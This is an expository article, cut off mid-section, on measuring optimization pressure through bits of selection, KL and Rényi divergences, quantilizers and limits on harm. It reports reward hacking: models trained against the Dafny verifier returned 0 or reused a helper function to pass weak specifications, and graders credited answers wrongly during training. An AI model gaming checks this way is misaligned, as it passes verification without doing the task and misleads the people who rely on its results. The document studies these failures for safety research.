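# Measuring optimization pressure: bits of selection, divergence from a base distribution, and limits on harm

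## Base distributions, optimized distributions and the distance between them

Optimization pressure is how strongly a system selects its outputs for a high score. A language model that writes only one answer applies none. The same model applies a lot if it writes ten thousand answers and returns the one that a grader scores highest, as does a model that its developers have trained for weeks against that grader. AI safety researchers want to measure this pressure because the score is nearly always a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Outputs whose scores don't reflect what people want are often rare, so a system that barely selects will seldom produce them.

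The *base distribution*, written Q, is the starting point for measuring optimization. It gives the probability of each output before any selection. Q can describe what an untuned model writes or what people do. For example, *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, suggests a distribution that tracks how likely a human is to perform each action. The *optimized distribution*, P, gives the probabilities after selection or training. The distance from Q to P measures the optimization, whatever mechanism produced P.

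*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the intuition with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random from a large heap will almost certainly get a sound apple without inspecting any. But someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples. The argument depends entirely on most of the apples being sound, and the paper raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

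### Why a proof of safety leaves room for harm

The question is most pressing in *guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, either a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI itself can be built in any way, even as an opaque network, as long as the verifier passes its proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that there is usually a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure", so that once an output passes, the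 specification gives no reason to optimize further. But a system with a task to do is usually also scored on how well it does the task, and that score still favors some passing outputs over others.

Program verification provides examples of the gap between a formal specification and the requirement it is meant to capture. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, takes code together with a specification and proves that the code meets the specification on every input. The proof does not check whether the specification matches the requirement in plain English. *claimcheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing the two, gives the example of a sorting routine whose specification requires output in increasing order but does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. A routine that always returns an empty list would pass. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues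 (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a routine meant to return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only a non-negative result. Code that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore has a valid proof.

Such gaps are common. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample of AI-written programs that had passed verification in three languages, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline in which every proof must refer to a separately written specification. On two benchmarks in the language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, though a failed test alone does not prove that the specification was at fault. They also reproduced another team's pipeline. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1%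 of that pipeline's programs, and 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their results. These studies are small and most of the failures are merely wrong answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a verified program would be dangerous.

They also come from off-the-shelf models rather than models trained against the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes an experiment that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the Dafny verifier and gave no reward for crude cheats such as rewriting the specification. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. On a packing problem whose specification required only a non-negative result, the trained model returned 0. On another problem, it called a helper function in the specification that already computed the answer.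 The thesis examined only five logged problems this way, so the share of the gain that came from exploits is unknown. When the experiment kept only problems that an AI judge had rated faithful and nontrivial, held-out reward peaked at 0.247, but those problems were also harder. The run omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the training objective held P near Q.

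*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the deterioration during training by comparing the verdicts of the weak grader that models were trained on with those of a stronger reference panel. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly credited in each stretch of training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the general point that a verifier's accuracy, measured before any search against it, stops holding once a search begins. A grader's error rate depends on the distribution of outputs it grades, and optimization changes that distribution.

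That suggests limiting how far optimization moves the output distribution from Q. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the intuition behind such limits, which is that a system needs more optimization pressure to discover reward hacking (scoring well by unwanted means) than to discover the behavior its designers want. The paper also says the limits would probably not be worthwhile, because they would weaken all of an agent's planning. The intuition fails in some cases, such as the packing problem, where returning 0 is far easier to find than a packing algorithm. Whether a limit helps depends on how rare the good and bad outputs are under Q, and on how much more likely optimization makes each of them.

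### The probability ratio and the divergences built from it

In this example, a system proposes *patches*, small changes to a program, and every patch is useless, useful or harmful. The rates below are far higher than realistic ones, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Outcome | Base Q | Optimized P | Ratio P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Useful | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5 |
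| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

The *probability ratio* P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely optimization has made the output x. Its average under Q is 1, so if some outputs become more likely, others must become less likely. If P gives some probability to an output that Q never produces, the ratio for that output is infinite. Taking logarithms lets us add ratios instead of multiplying them. Base 2 gives the result in *bits*, where one bit is a doubling of probability. Base e gives it in *nats*, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The harmful patch is ten times more likely than before, a gain of 3.32 bits or 2.30 nats.

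A *divergence* condenses all the ratios into one number. The most familiar is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

For the patches this is 0.45 ln 0.5 + 0.45 ln 5 + 0.10 ln 10 = 0.643 nats, or 0.927 bits. It is a distance only in a loose sense, because swapping P and Q changes the result to 0.456 nats.

KL belongs to a larger family. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the *Rényi divergence* of order α, for positive α other than 1, as

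D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

The formula looks opaque until one pulls a factor of P(x) out of each term. What remains is the ratio raised to the power α − 1 and averaged under P, so the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of a generalized mean of the ratio. As α approaches 1 the mean becomes the geometric mean and the divergence becomes KL. At order 2 it is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As α grows without limit only the largest ratio counts, which gives the *max-divergence*:

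D_∞(P‖Q) = ln max [P(x)/Q(x)]

Saying that no ratio exceeds a *cap* k is therefore the same as saying that the max-divergence is at most ln k.

| Divergence of P from Q | Mean of the ratio under P | Value of that mean | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | geometric | 1.90 | 0.643 | 0.927 |
| Rényi, order 2 | arithmetic | 3.475 | 1.246 | 1.797 |
| Rényi, order 3 | root mean square | 4.62 | 1.531 | 2.209 |
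| Max-divergence (order ∞) | largest value | 10 | 2.303 | 3.322 |

The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the ratio under Q:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x)

Here the χ² divergence is 0.225 + 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.475. It and the Rényi divergence of order 2 can each be computed from the other, since D_2 = ln(1 + χ²), which here is ln 3.475 ≈ 1.246.

The values in the table, in nats, rise from top to bottom because, as van Erven and Harremoës prove, the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, just as a generalized mean never falls as its exponent grows. An upper limit on the divergence at one order therefore holds at every lower order, and a cap on the ratio of P to Q limits the divergence at every order. But a limit at a lower order need not hold at a higher one. If Q produces some output once in a billion draws and P produces it once in a thousand, the ratio is a million,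 but that output adds only about 0.014 nats to the KL divergence.

van Erven and Harremoës also show that processing outputs further, for instance by lumping several together, can never increase a divergence. If someone records only whether a patch is harmful, Q becomes (0.99, 0.01), P becomes (0.90, 0.10), and the KL divergence drops from 0.643 to 0.144 nats. A limit on the divergence over full outputs therefore also limits it over the bare question of harm, even when nobody knows how to sort the outputs into the two classes.

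### From ratios to expected harm

Let h(x) be the harm that output x does, for instance 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Expected harm under P is Σ P(x) h(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing, so long as Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) is, and gives

E_P[h] = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) = E_Q[(P/Q) · h]

Expected harm under the optimized distribution equals the average of harm times the ratio, taken over the base distribution. Statisticians call this a *change of measure*. In the toy patch example, only the harmful outcome contributes, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.10, which is the harmful share of P.

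*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to judge a new decision rule from data generated by an older, safe one. The agent cannot know in advance how the world will respond to an action, but it knows exactly how each candidate rule would distribute its actions. It can therefore compute the ratios and reweight the old observations. This assumes that the environment stays the same between the old data and the new deployment.

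Reweighting old data works when harm is common enough to appear in the data. The *base harm rate* p is the probability that a draw from Q is harmful. If p is one in a million, a hundred thousand observations will probably contain no harm, and the reweighted average will then be zero however large the ratio is on the harmful outputs. Nobody can check the ratio at those outputs directly either, because an incomplete specification does not identify them. A guarantee then has to come from a limit on the ratio everywhere, or on some average of it, and choosing a divergence means choosing which limit to impose.

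### What restriction to a verified set does

A verifier changes the distribution before any score comes into play. Call the outputs that pass the *verified set* A, and let a be the probability that a draw from Q lands in it. A system that draws from Q until something passes has the distribution

Q_A(x) = Q(x)/a for x in A, and 0 otherwise.

Every passing output becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/a. Van Erven and Harremoës use this case as their opening example because the Rényi divergence of Q_A from Q is ln(1/a) at every order.

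Verification also changes the harm rate. Harmful outputs that pass have a total probability of at most p under Q, so their share of Q_A is at most p/a. The bound is exact when every harmful output passes. Suppose a check on the toy patches tests only whether the bug is gone, and both useful and harmful patches remove it. Then a is 0.10, and the verified base is 90% useful and 10% harmful. The check has raised the harm rate tenfold, from 1% to 10%, by discarding the harmless failures. A filter that also rejected the harmful patches would have reduced the rate to zero. Without knowing how much harm a filter rejects, we can guarantee only that the harm rate is at most p/a.

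Later selection multiplies on top. If a further step makes some verified output c times likelier than it was under Q_A, that output is c/a times likelier than under Q. Should the further step double the harmful patches' share to 20%, their ratio to the original base is 20. In logarithms the two stages add, and because the factor 1/a is the same throughout the verified set, they add at every order:

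D_α(P‖Q) = D_α(P‖Q_A) + ln(1/a)

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the restriction step on its own. They had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's standard unit tests, then ran a much larger hidden test suite on the programs that passed. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but on any given problem they don't change the proportion of passing programs that are wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the probability that a passing program is correct, and for weaker models this limit was often below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Harder problems take more attempts and have a higher proportion of false passes, so across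 a whole benchmark the extra attempts add a disproportionate number of errors.

Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which have no false positives. That is right for a theorem whose statement is fixed and correct, but for software it holds only relative to the specification, as the routine that returns 0 shows. The set of programs that pass a proof checker therefore includes harmful ones, like any other verified set.

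### The running example: software patches

A more realistic version of the patch system has much smaller probabilities. The system proposes patches for a difficult bug, a formal verifier discards those that break the specification, and Q denotes the base distribution after this step. One draw in a thousand from Q solves the task. One in a million is harmful, for example because it opens a route for an attacker that the specification doesn't forbid. These figures already include the factor 1/a, so if one raw proposal in ten passes the verifier, one raw proposal in ten million is harmful and passes. Nobody can identify the harmful patches by inspection. The proxy is a score from tests and an automated reviewer, and nothing guarantees that harmful patches score badly on it.

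Without optimization, the system is very safe but nearly useless. For it to solve the task almost every time, P must make successful patches roughly a thousand times more likely than Q does. If harmful patches also became a thousand times more likely, one output in a thousand would be harmful, and a millionfold increase would make harm certain.

Two simple selection rules can produce the increase. A *quantilizer*, proposed by Taylor, draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. According to MIRI, this keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times that of the base. *Best-of-n* draws n outputs independently from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this rule for language models.

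## Counting bits of selection

The oldest measure of optimization in AI safety looks only at the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some measure of how large a set of outcomes is. For a finite list, that can be a simple count. Optimization power is then

bits = −log₂ (fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

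A system that achieves the best of 1,024 possible outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1/1,024 is (½)¹⁰. One that achieves the fourth best scores 8 bits, because 4/1,024 is (½)⁸. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky takes logarithms because these fractions quickly become tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

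The formula doesn't refer to any mechanism, so the same unit applies to evolution, a search program and an engineer. The bits also measure how surprising the outcome would be if nothing had been optimizing, so a high figure is evidence that something was. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems and treats the measure as an ideal that practical methods approximate.

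In the running example, one verified patch in a thousand solves the task, so finding a working patch takes about 10 bits of selection. One patch in a million is harmful, so deliberately finding a harmful one would take about 20 bits. This gap makes the measure attractive for safety because it suggests that a system could select hard enough to find useful outputs without often producing the rare harmful ones.

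### Choosing what to count against

The number of bits we get by counting outcomes depends on how finely we divide them. A working patch scores 1 bit if the only outcomes are "works" and "fails", but 10 bits if we count 1,023 ways of failing separately, because it is then one outcome of 1,024.

Yudkowsky's definition allows a probability measure in place of a count, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) starts with one. It assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which serves as the base distribution Q and describes what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The number of bits is −log₂ of the probability, under this distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so 2 bits means a one-in-four chance. Splitting failure into more specific outcomes doesn't change the number of bits, because the total probability of failure stays the same.

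The figure now depends on Q instead. A working patch is worth about 10 bits relative to the verified base. It is worth 13.3 bits relative to the raw proposals if only one in ten of them passes the verifier. Relative to random typing on a keyboard with 95 characters, it is worth 657 bits if only one particular patch of 100 characters would work.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that choosing the default distribution was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but measuring how much harder requires already knowing what usually happens in each place. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) partly addresses this by putting a reference agent in the environment, perhaps one that does nothing, and using the resulting distribution of states as the default, though someone still has to choose the agent.

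A related worry is that the number of bits depends on what the observer knows. The researcher Alex Altair, who has developed Yudkowsky's measure further, imagines sending probes to a cloudy planet and finding that they roll toward each other after landing. This would surprise an observer who expected flat ground, but not one who knew the planet had craters. Another commenter objected that an observer who knew everything would then never see an optimizer. The reply was that the measure is Bayesian by design. It compares the outcome with what one would expect if no optimizer were present, so the optimizer is still there even after the observer learns of it and is no longer surprised.

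The number of bits has no single true value because it depends on the choice of base distribution Q. This matters less for limiting harm, because developers can pick a Q they have reason to trust and measure how far the system has moved from it. But the bits don't show whether Q deserved that trust, since a system can be zero bits from a dangerous Q.

### How much better is better?

Even without optimization, a random draw from a long ranked list of outcomes scores about 1.44 bits on average, because half of all draws land in the top half, a quarter in the top quarter, and so on. Altair therefore puts more weight on the difference in bits between two states. If the aim is to get heads on three coins, two heads score 1 bit, since half of all results are at least that good, and three heads score 3 bits, since only one in eight results is that good. Turning over the last coin to get the third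 head therefore adds 2 bits.

When an action could lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over them. A ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to justify such an average. Altair gives an example with five outcomes, ranked from A (worst) to E (best), and two gambles. The first has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The second has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Nobody can say which gamble is better without knowing how much better each outcome is than the one below it.

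Ranking gambles by their average bits confuses rarity with value. If all five outcomes are equally likely by default, the first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second ranks higher. If the default instead gives E a 60% chance, A 25%, and the rest 5% each, the averages become 0.56 and 0.44, and the first ranks higher. The ranking reverses because the default probabilities have changed, even though the outcomes are exactly as good as before.

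*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that comparing agents by summing expected bits is ordinary reward maximization with bits as the reward, and it doubts that a pure ranking is much use in an uncertain world. Altair replies that only agents choose between gambles. Natural selection moves a population up an ordering without weighing one gamble against another, so a measure of optimization in general doesn't need to assign weights to outcomes. This seems right for optimization in general, but a limit on harm has to reflect how much worse a catastrophe is than a wrong answer. A ranking doesn't include that information, so the harm function h(x) has to come from somewhere else.

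Several proposals try to include the size of the improvement in the bit count. They usually use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The function's scale and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer, so a sound measure shouldn't change when the function is rescaled or shifted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries counting utility upward from the worst outcome, and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This share is unaffected by rescaling and shifting, but it depends on which outcome is chosen as the worst.

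If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, the best one contributes 10 of the 19 units, so achieving it scores 0.93 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that is worth −1,000 and has no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, because the best outcome now contributes 1,010 of 3,019 units, counted from the new minimum. The score rises even though the outcomes that can happen are the same as before.

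The alignment researcher John Wentworth instead turned the utility function u into a probability distribution. In base 2, each outcome gets a probability M(x) proportional to 2^u(x), so better outcomes get higher probability. The average of −log₂ M(x) over an agent's outcomes is then a constant minus its expected utility. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code built for M. The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it equates one extra bit with one extra unit of utility. Doubling the utility scale doubles the bits, so the result is not useful as a measure of optimization. The post does not find a measure that passes all its tests.

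### Solved games and lucky draws

Computers can now play perfect checkers, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the game therefore takes no optimization power, since a program can work through it as mechanically as water runs downhill. Others replied that somebody still had to produce the solution, and that it would be odd for something to stop being an optimization problem once someone solves it.

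With a fixed Q, the second view follows from the definition. Perfect games are still just as rare among random legal moves, so they score the same number of bits. The solution has reduced the effort of finding good moves, which a later comment on the post distinguishes from power. Harm depends on power, so a trained model that writes a harmful patch at the first attempt is no safer than one that finds the patch among a million drafts, though the first model uses far less computation.

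Another objection is to treating bits as evidence of an optimizer. The formula adds up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the actual one, much as a p-value adds up the probability of every result at least as extreme. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter who raised this objection wanted to compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimizer.

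That comparison is the probability ratio P(x)/Q(x). Calculating it requires the whole distribution P. Judging how hard a system selects also requires the whole distribution, because a system that doesn't select at all still sometimes produces good outcomes by chance.

### From bits to a divergence

One simple rule makes the two approaches agree. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction 2^−b of Q has the distribution

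P(x) = 2^b · Q(x) in the top fraction, and 0 elsewhere.

Every output that P can produce is 2^b times as likely under P as under the base distribution. This ratio is constant, as it is when outputs are restricted to a verified set, so every Rényi divergence of P from the base distribution, including the KL divergence and the max-divergence, is exactly b bits.

With b = 10, the quantilizer for the patch system keeps the top 1/1,024 of patches, slightly fewer than the 1 in 1,000 that solve the task. If the proxy ranks working patches above all others, every output works. Harmful patches make up at most 1,024 in a million outputs, or about 0.1%, even if all of them get top scores.

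However, a model can diverge far from the base distribution Q without being selected for better outputs. KL divergence counts every change to the distribution, whether or not the change raises the score. For example, a model that always returns the same useless patch, one that Q produces once in a billion draws, has a KL divergence of about 30 bits, but its output is no better than a typical draw from Q. A system can therefore reach its divergence limit through changes of style alone and get no better at its task.

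### Quantilizing and limiting the length of outputs

Each bit of selection halves the options, and a string of b bits picks one option out of 2^b, so b bits of selection might be equivalent to b bits of output. In November 2021 itaibn0, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that a quantilizer with q = 2^−b performs about as well, for any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can only output strategies b bits long. "About as well" means that one of them may need a fixed number c of extra bits to match the other. The strategies can be programs, so a short string can encode a long and complicated plan.

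The first half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the base distribution favors short strategies, so that any strategy b bits long has a probability of at least 2^−(b+c). The optimizer picks the best of these strategies. Its choice and the strategies ranked above it together have a probability of at least 2^−(b+c), so they fill the top 2^−(b+c) of the base distribution. A quantilizer that samples only from that fraction therefore draws a strategy at least as good as the optimizer's.

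For the other half, take a fixed, numbered list of strategies that a pseudo-random generator has sampled from the base. On average, one in 2^b belongs to the top 2^−b. With b = 10, the first 10,240 entries will almost certainly include such a strategy, since the chance that they don't is about 1 in 22,000. Fourteen bits are enough to give its position on the list. The optimizer also needs a fixed number of bits to describe the generator and to encode the instruction to carry out the strategy at that position. With those extra bits, it can specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's threshold. Because it is a perfect optimizer, it will output that strategy or a better one.

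itaibn0 concluded from this that quantilizers are a failure. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had generally found the idea unsatisfactory, so quantilizers, as an equivalent idea, should fare no better. One problem with such restrictions is that even a small output, such as a few lines of code sent to a server, can start a much larger process.

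The proof doesn't fully support that claim, because it compares how well the two systems achieve the goal but not how much harm they do along the way. The quantilizer chooses at random from its top fraction of strategies, which keeps any particular harmful strategy unlikely. The bounded optimizer always takes the best strategy it can specify, so harm is certain if that strategy is harmful.

The constant c also matters much more for harm than for performance, and an equivalence "up to a constant" can hide the entire safety margin. In the patch example, adding 10 bits to an allowance of 10 raises the worst case from about a 0.1% chance of harm to certain harm.

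The first half of the proof works only if every short program is reasonably likely under the base distribution. A base of human behavior may not meet this condition. For example, a program a few dozen bits long might do something that no human would do in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer over human behavior would almost never choose that program, but the bounded optimizer could. The equivalence is most worrying for bases that favor simple programs, as learned models may. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

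### What one observed bit is worth

So far the system has chosen its output without learning anything new about the world. Wentworth conjectured that each bit it observes before choosing allows at most one additional bit of optimization.

In Wentworth's version of the problem, someone gives the system a random goal, and the system tries to bring about a matching outcome. The bits of optimization measure how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A coin toss sets the first switch and the system sets the second. If the system can't see the first switch, the lamp is on half the time whatever the system does, so it achieves zero bits. If it can see the first switch, it can control whether the lamp is on, so it achieves one bit.

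The conjecture fails when a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A system that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. A system that has seen the password transmits all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization. One commenter suspected that locks are a special, artificial case. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, takes few bits and yields a great deal of food and explosives.

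An older theorem looks like the conjecture and is nevertheless true. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how far a controller reduces a system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state in bits. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, sets it up with three variables: the initial state of the environment, the action, and the resulting state. In words, the result is

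entropy reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + bits observed

The password doesn't break this rule, because the theorem's middle term is the best that a blind controller could do from any starting distribution, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains. In one such distribution, the password is fixed at a known value. A blind controller that always types that value gets through every time, so the middle term already includes the million-bit effect. The theorem therefore gives little assurance in cases that involve locks.

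*Do-Divergence* compares the outcomes of a system that reacts to its observations with those of a baseline that takes each action just as often but ignores what it sees. The KL divergence between the two sets of outcomes can't exceed the mutual information between observations and actions, which is the number of bits the actions reveal about the observations. The paper's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one side of a box. Sorting n molecules produces a divergence of n bits, one for each molecule's side, so the demon's actions must carry at least n bits of information about where the molecules are.

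This holds because the mutual information is itself a KL divergence between the actual observation-action pairs and pairs in which the two are independent. Processing a pair produces the outcome, and processing never increases a divergence.

Measured this way, the password case comes to exactly 50 bits. Each message, whatever its length, gets through 2^50 times as often as it would with blind guessing. Here an observed bit is worth at most one bit. But those bits measure how much likelier the outcome has become, so limiting them does not limit how much the outcome matters.

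In the patch system, the protection from a cap on probability ratios depends largely on what the base model can read. Suppose a harmful patch has to contain a 50-bit password that the base model has never seen. If every probability ratio is capped at 10 bits, the optimized system produces such a patch at most about once in a trillion outputs. But if the base model reads a configuration file that contains the password, copying it into a patch may be quite likely under Q, and the optimized system can then do it using almost none of its 10-bit budget.

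## The case for a budget on KL divergence

Developers who limit optimization in language models usually use the KL divergence. Most subtract a multiple of D_KL(P‖Q) from the score during training, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. A *budget* ε is stricter because it sets a fixed limit on D_KL(P‖Q). The case for KL rests on two results that both follow from one line of algebra. The first identifies the distribution that gains the most proxy score for a given divergence, and the second bounds the harm that any distribution within the budget can do.

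### The most score for a given divergence

Let r(x) be the proxy score of output x, and let λ be a positive price, in units of score, for each nat of divergence. The *exponentially tilted* distribution is

P_λ(x) = Q(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^(r/λ)]

It multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other distribution P,

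ln [P(x)/P_λ(x)] = ln [P(x)/Q(x)] − r(x)/λ + ln Z

Averaging this under P turns the logarithms of the ratios into KL divergences. Multiplying by λ and rearranging then gives

E_P[r] = λ · D_KL(P‖Q) + λ ln Z − λ · D_KL(P‖P_λ)

The last divergence is zero if P equals P_λ and positive otherwise. Any other distribution that is as close to Q as P_λ must therefore have a lower expected score. A lower λ gives a stronger tilt and a larger divergence from Q, so varying λ produces the best distribution for each budget.

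The toy patches show that the same average score can be reached with less divergence. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point to every patch that removes the bug, whether useful or harmful, and 0 to the useless ones. The earlier optimized distribution, with 10% harmful patches, averages 0.55 points at a divergence of 0.643 nats. A tilt that multiplies the weight of every bug-removing patch by 11 also averages 0.55 points, but its divergence is only 0.626 nats and only 5.5% of its patches are harmful. The first distribution diverges more because it favors harmful patches over useful ones, which does not raise the score.

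### Bayesian updating and the price of information

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as an update on evidence. The base model Q is the prior, the factor e^(r/λ) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then approximates that posterior. If the evidence is a strict requirement, such as a ban on curse words, the posterior is Q restricted to the outputs that meet it, as with restriction to a verified set.

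On this view, the KL term is part of the goal rather than a safety measure added afterwards. Without it, the ideal model would return the highest-scoring text every time, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier work in which models trained only for reward lost fluency and variety in translation, summarization and dialogue. But errors in the proxy carry over into the posterior. If the proxy overrates a harmful patch, the patch's probability grows exponentially with the size of the error.

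Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the formula from the cost of making a decision. They describe a decision as a narrowing of possibilities and assume that its cost depends only on how probable the narrower set was, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable results cost more. Only a multiple of −ln(probability) meets all three conditions. Their physical model is a gas molecule in a box at constant temperature, where halving the space open to the molecule takes the same amount of work however small that space already is.

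A decision maker who starts with habits Q and loses λ units of utility per nat of divergence from Q does best by drawing from the tilted distribution. When λ is near zero, the decision maker almost always takes the best option, and when λ is very large, the decision maker keeps to old habits. This penalty is not a measure of computing time or memory, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier statement of the theory, leaves the relation between them for future work.

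Ortega and Braun also let the parameter 1/λ be negative. The formula then tilts Q toward the worst outcomes and describes a pessimist's expectations. The tilted distribution is also the worst case under a KL budget.

### From a budget to a limit on harm

The identity for the proxy score holds for any function of the output, including the harm h(x). Its last term can only make the right-hand side smaller. Dropping that term leaves the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*, named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

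E_P[h] ≤ λ · D_KL(P‖Q) + λ ln E_Q[e^(h/λ)] for every λ > 0

If the divergence is at most ε, expected harm is therefore at most

min over λ > 0 of { λε + λ ln E_Q[e^(h/λ)] }

This expression depends only on the base distribution, the harm function and the budget, so the guarantee covers every proxy and every training method. It is also as tight as possible, because tilting Q toward harm until the divergence reaches ε produces exactly this much harm, unless the budget is so large that the worst outcome is certain.

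Two special cases make the formula easier to use. If harm always lies between 0 and 1, a lemma due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the second term to E_Q[h] + 1/(8λ). The best choice of λ is then 1/√(8ε), and the result is a form of *Pinsker's inequality*, with ε in nats:

E_P[h] ≤ E_Q[h] + √(ε/2)

The other case is *sub-Gaussian* harm, whose extremes under Q are no more severe than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The second term is then at most E_Q[h] + σ²/(2λ), and the best λ gives

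E_P[h] ≤ E_Q[h] + σ√(2ε)

With a budget of 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, average harm can rise by at most 3.7 standard deviations. Quadrupling the budget only doubles the possible increase. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument to derive a limit on how much reward a model can gain. For a normally distributed score, the tilted distribution reaches the limit exactly. This could explain why Korbak and colleagues found that the expected reward of language models rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training, a pattern they left unexplained. With heavier tails, the average of e^(h/λ) can be infinite for every λ, and the inequality then gives no limit.

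KL works best for moderate harms like these, such as a gradual loss of quality across many outputs. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case formula to models that other people will later fine-tune. The method trains a model so that reward stays high across all models within a KL budget of it, which in practice means giving extra weight to its worst answers. After further training on code, models trained this way on mathematics had 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than models trained with a standard method.

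They also measured how quickly safety training wears off. They trained several models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics under a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence grew, though less in larger models. Most settings stayed below 0.3 nats per token, and around that level helpfulness nearly collapsed. These divergences are large for a whole answer because they add up across tokens. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token reply is 30 nats, or about 43 bits, from the base distribution.

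### When harm is rare

The running example has a yes-or-no harm that occurs once in a million draws from the verified base. Suppose harm has probability x under P. Sorting outputs into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence, so P must have a KL divergence of at least

kl(x‖p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln [(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

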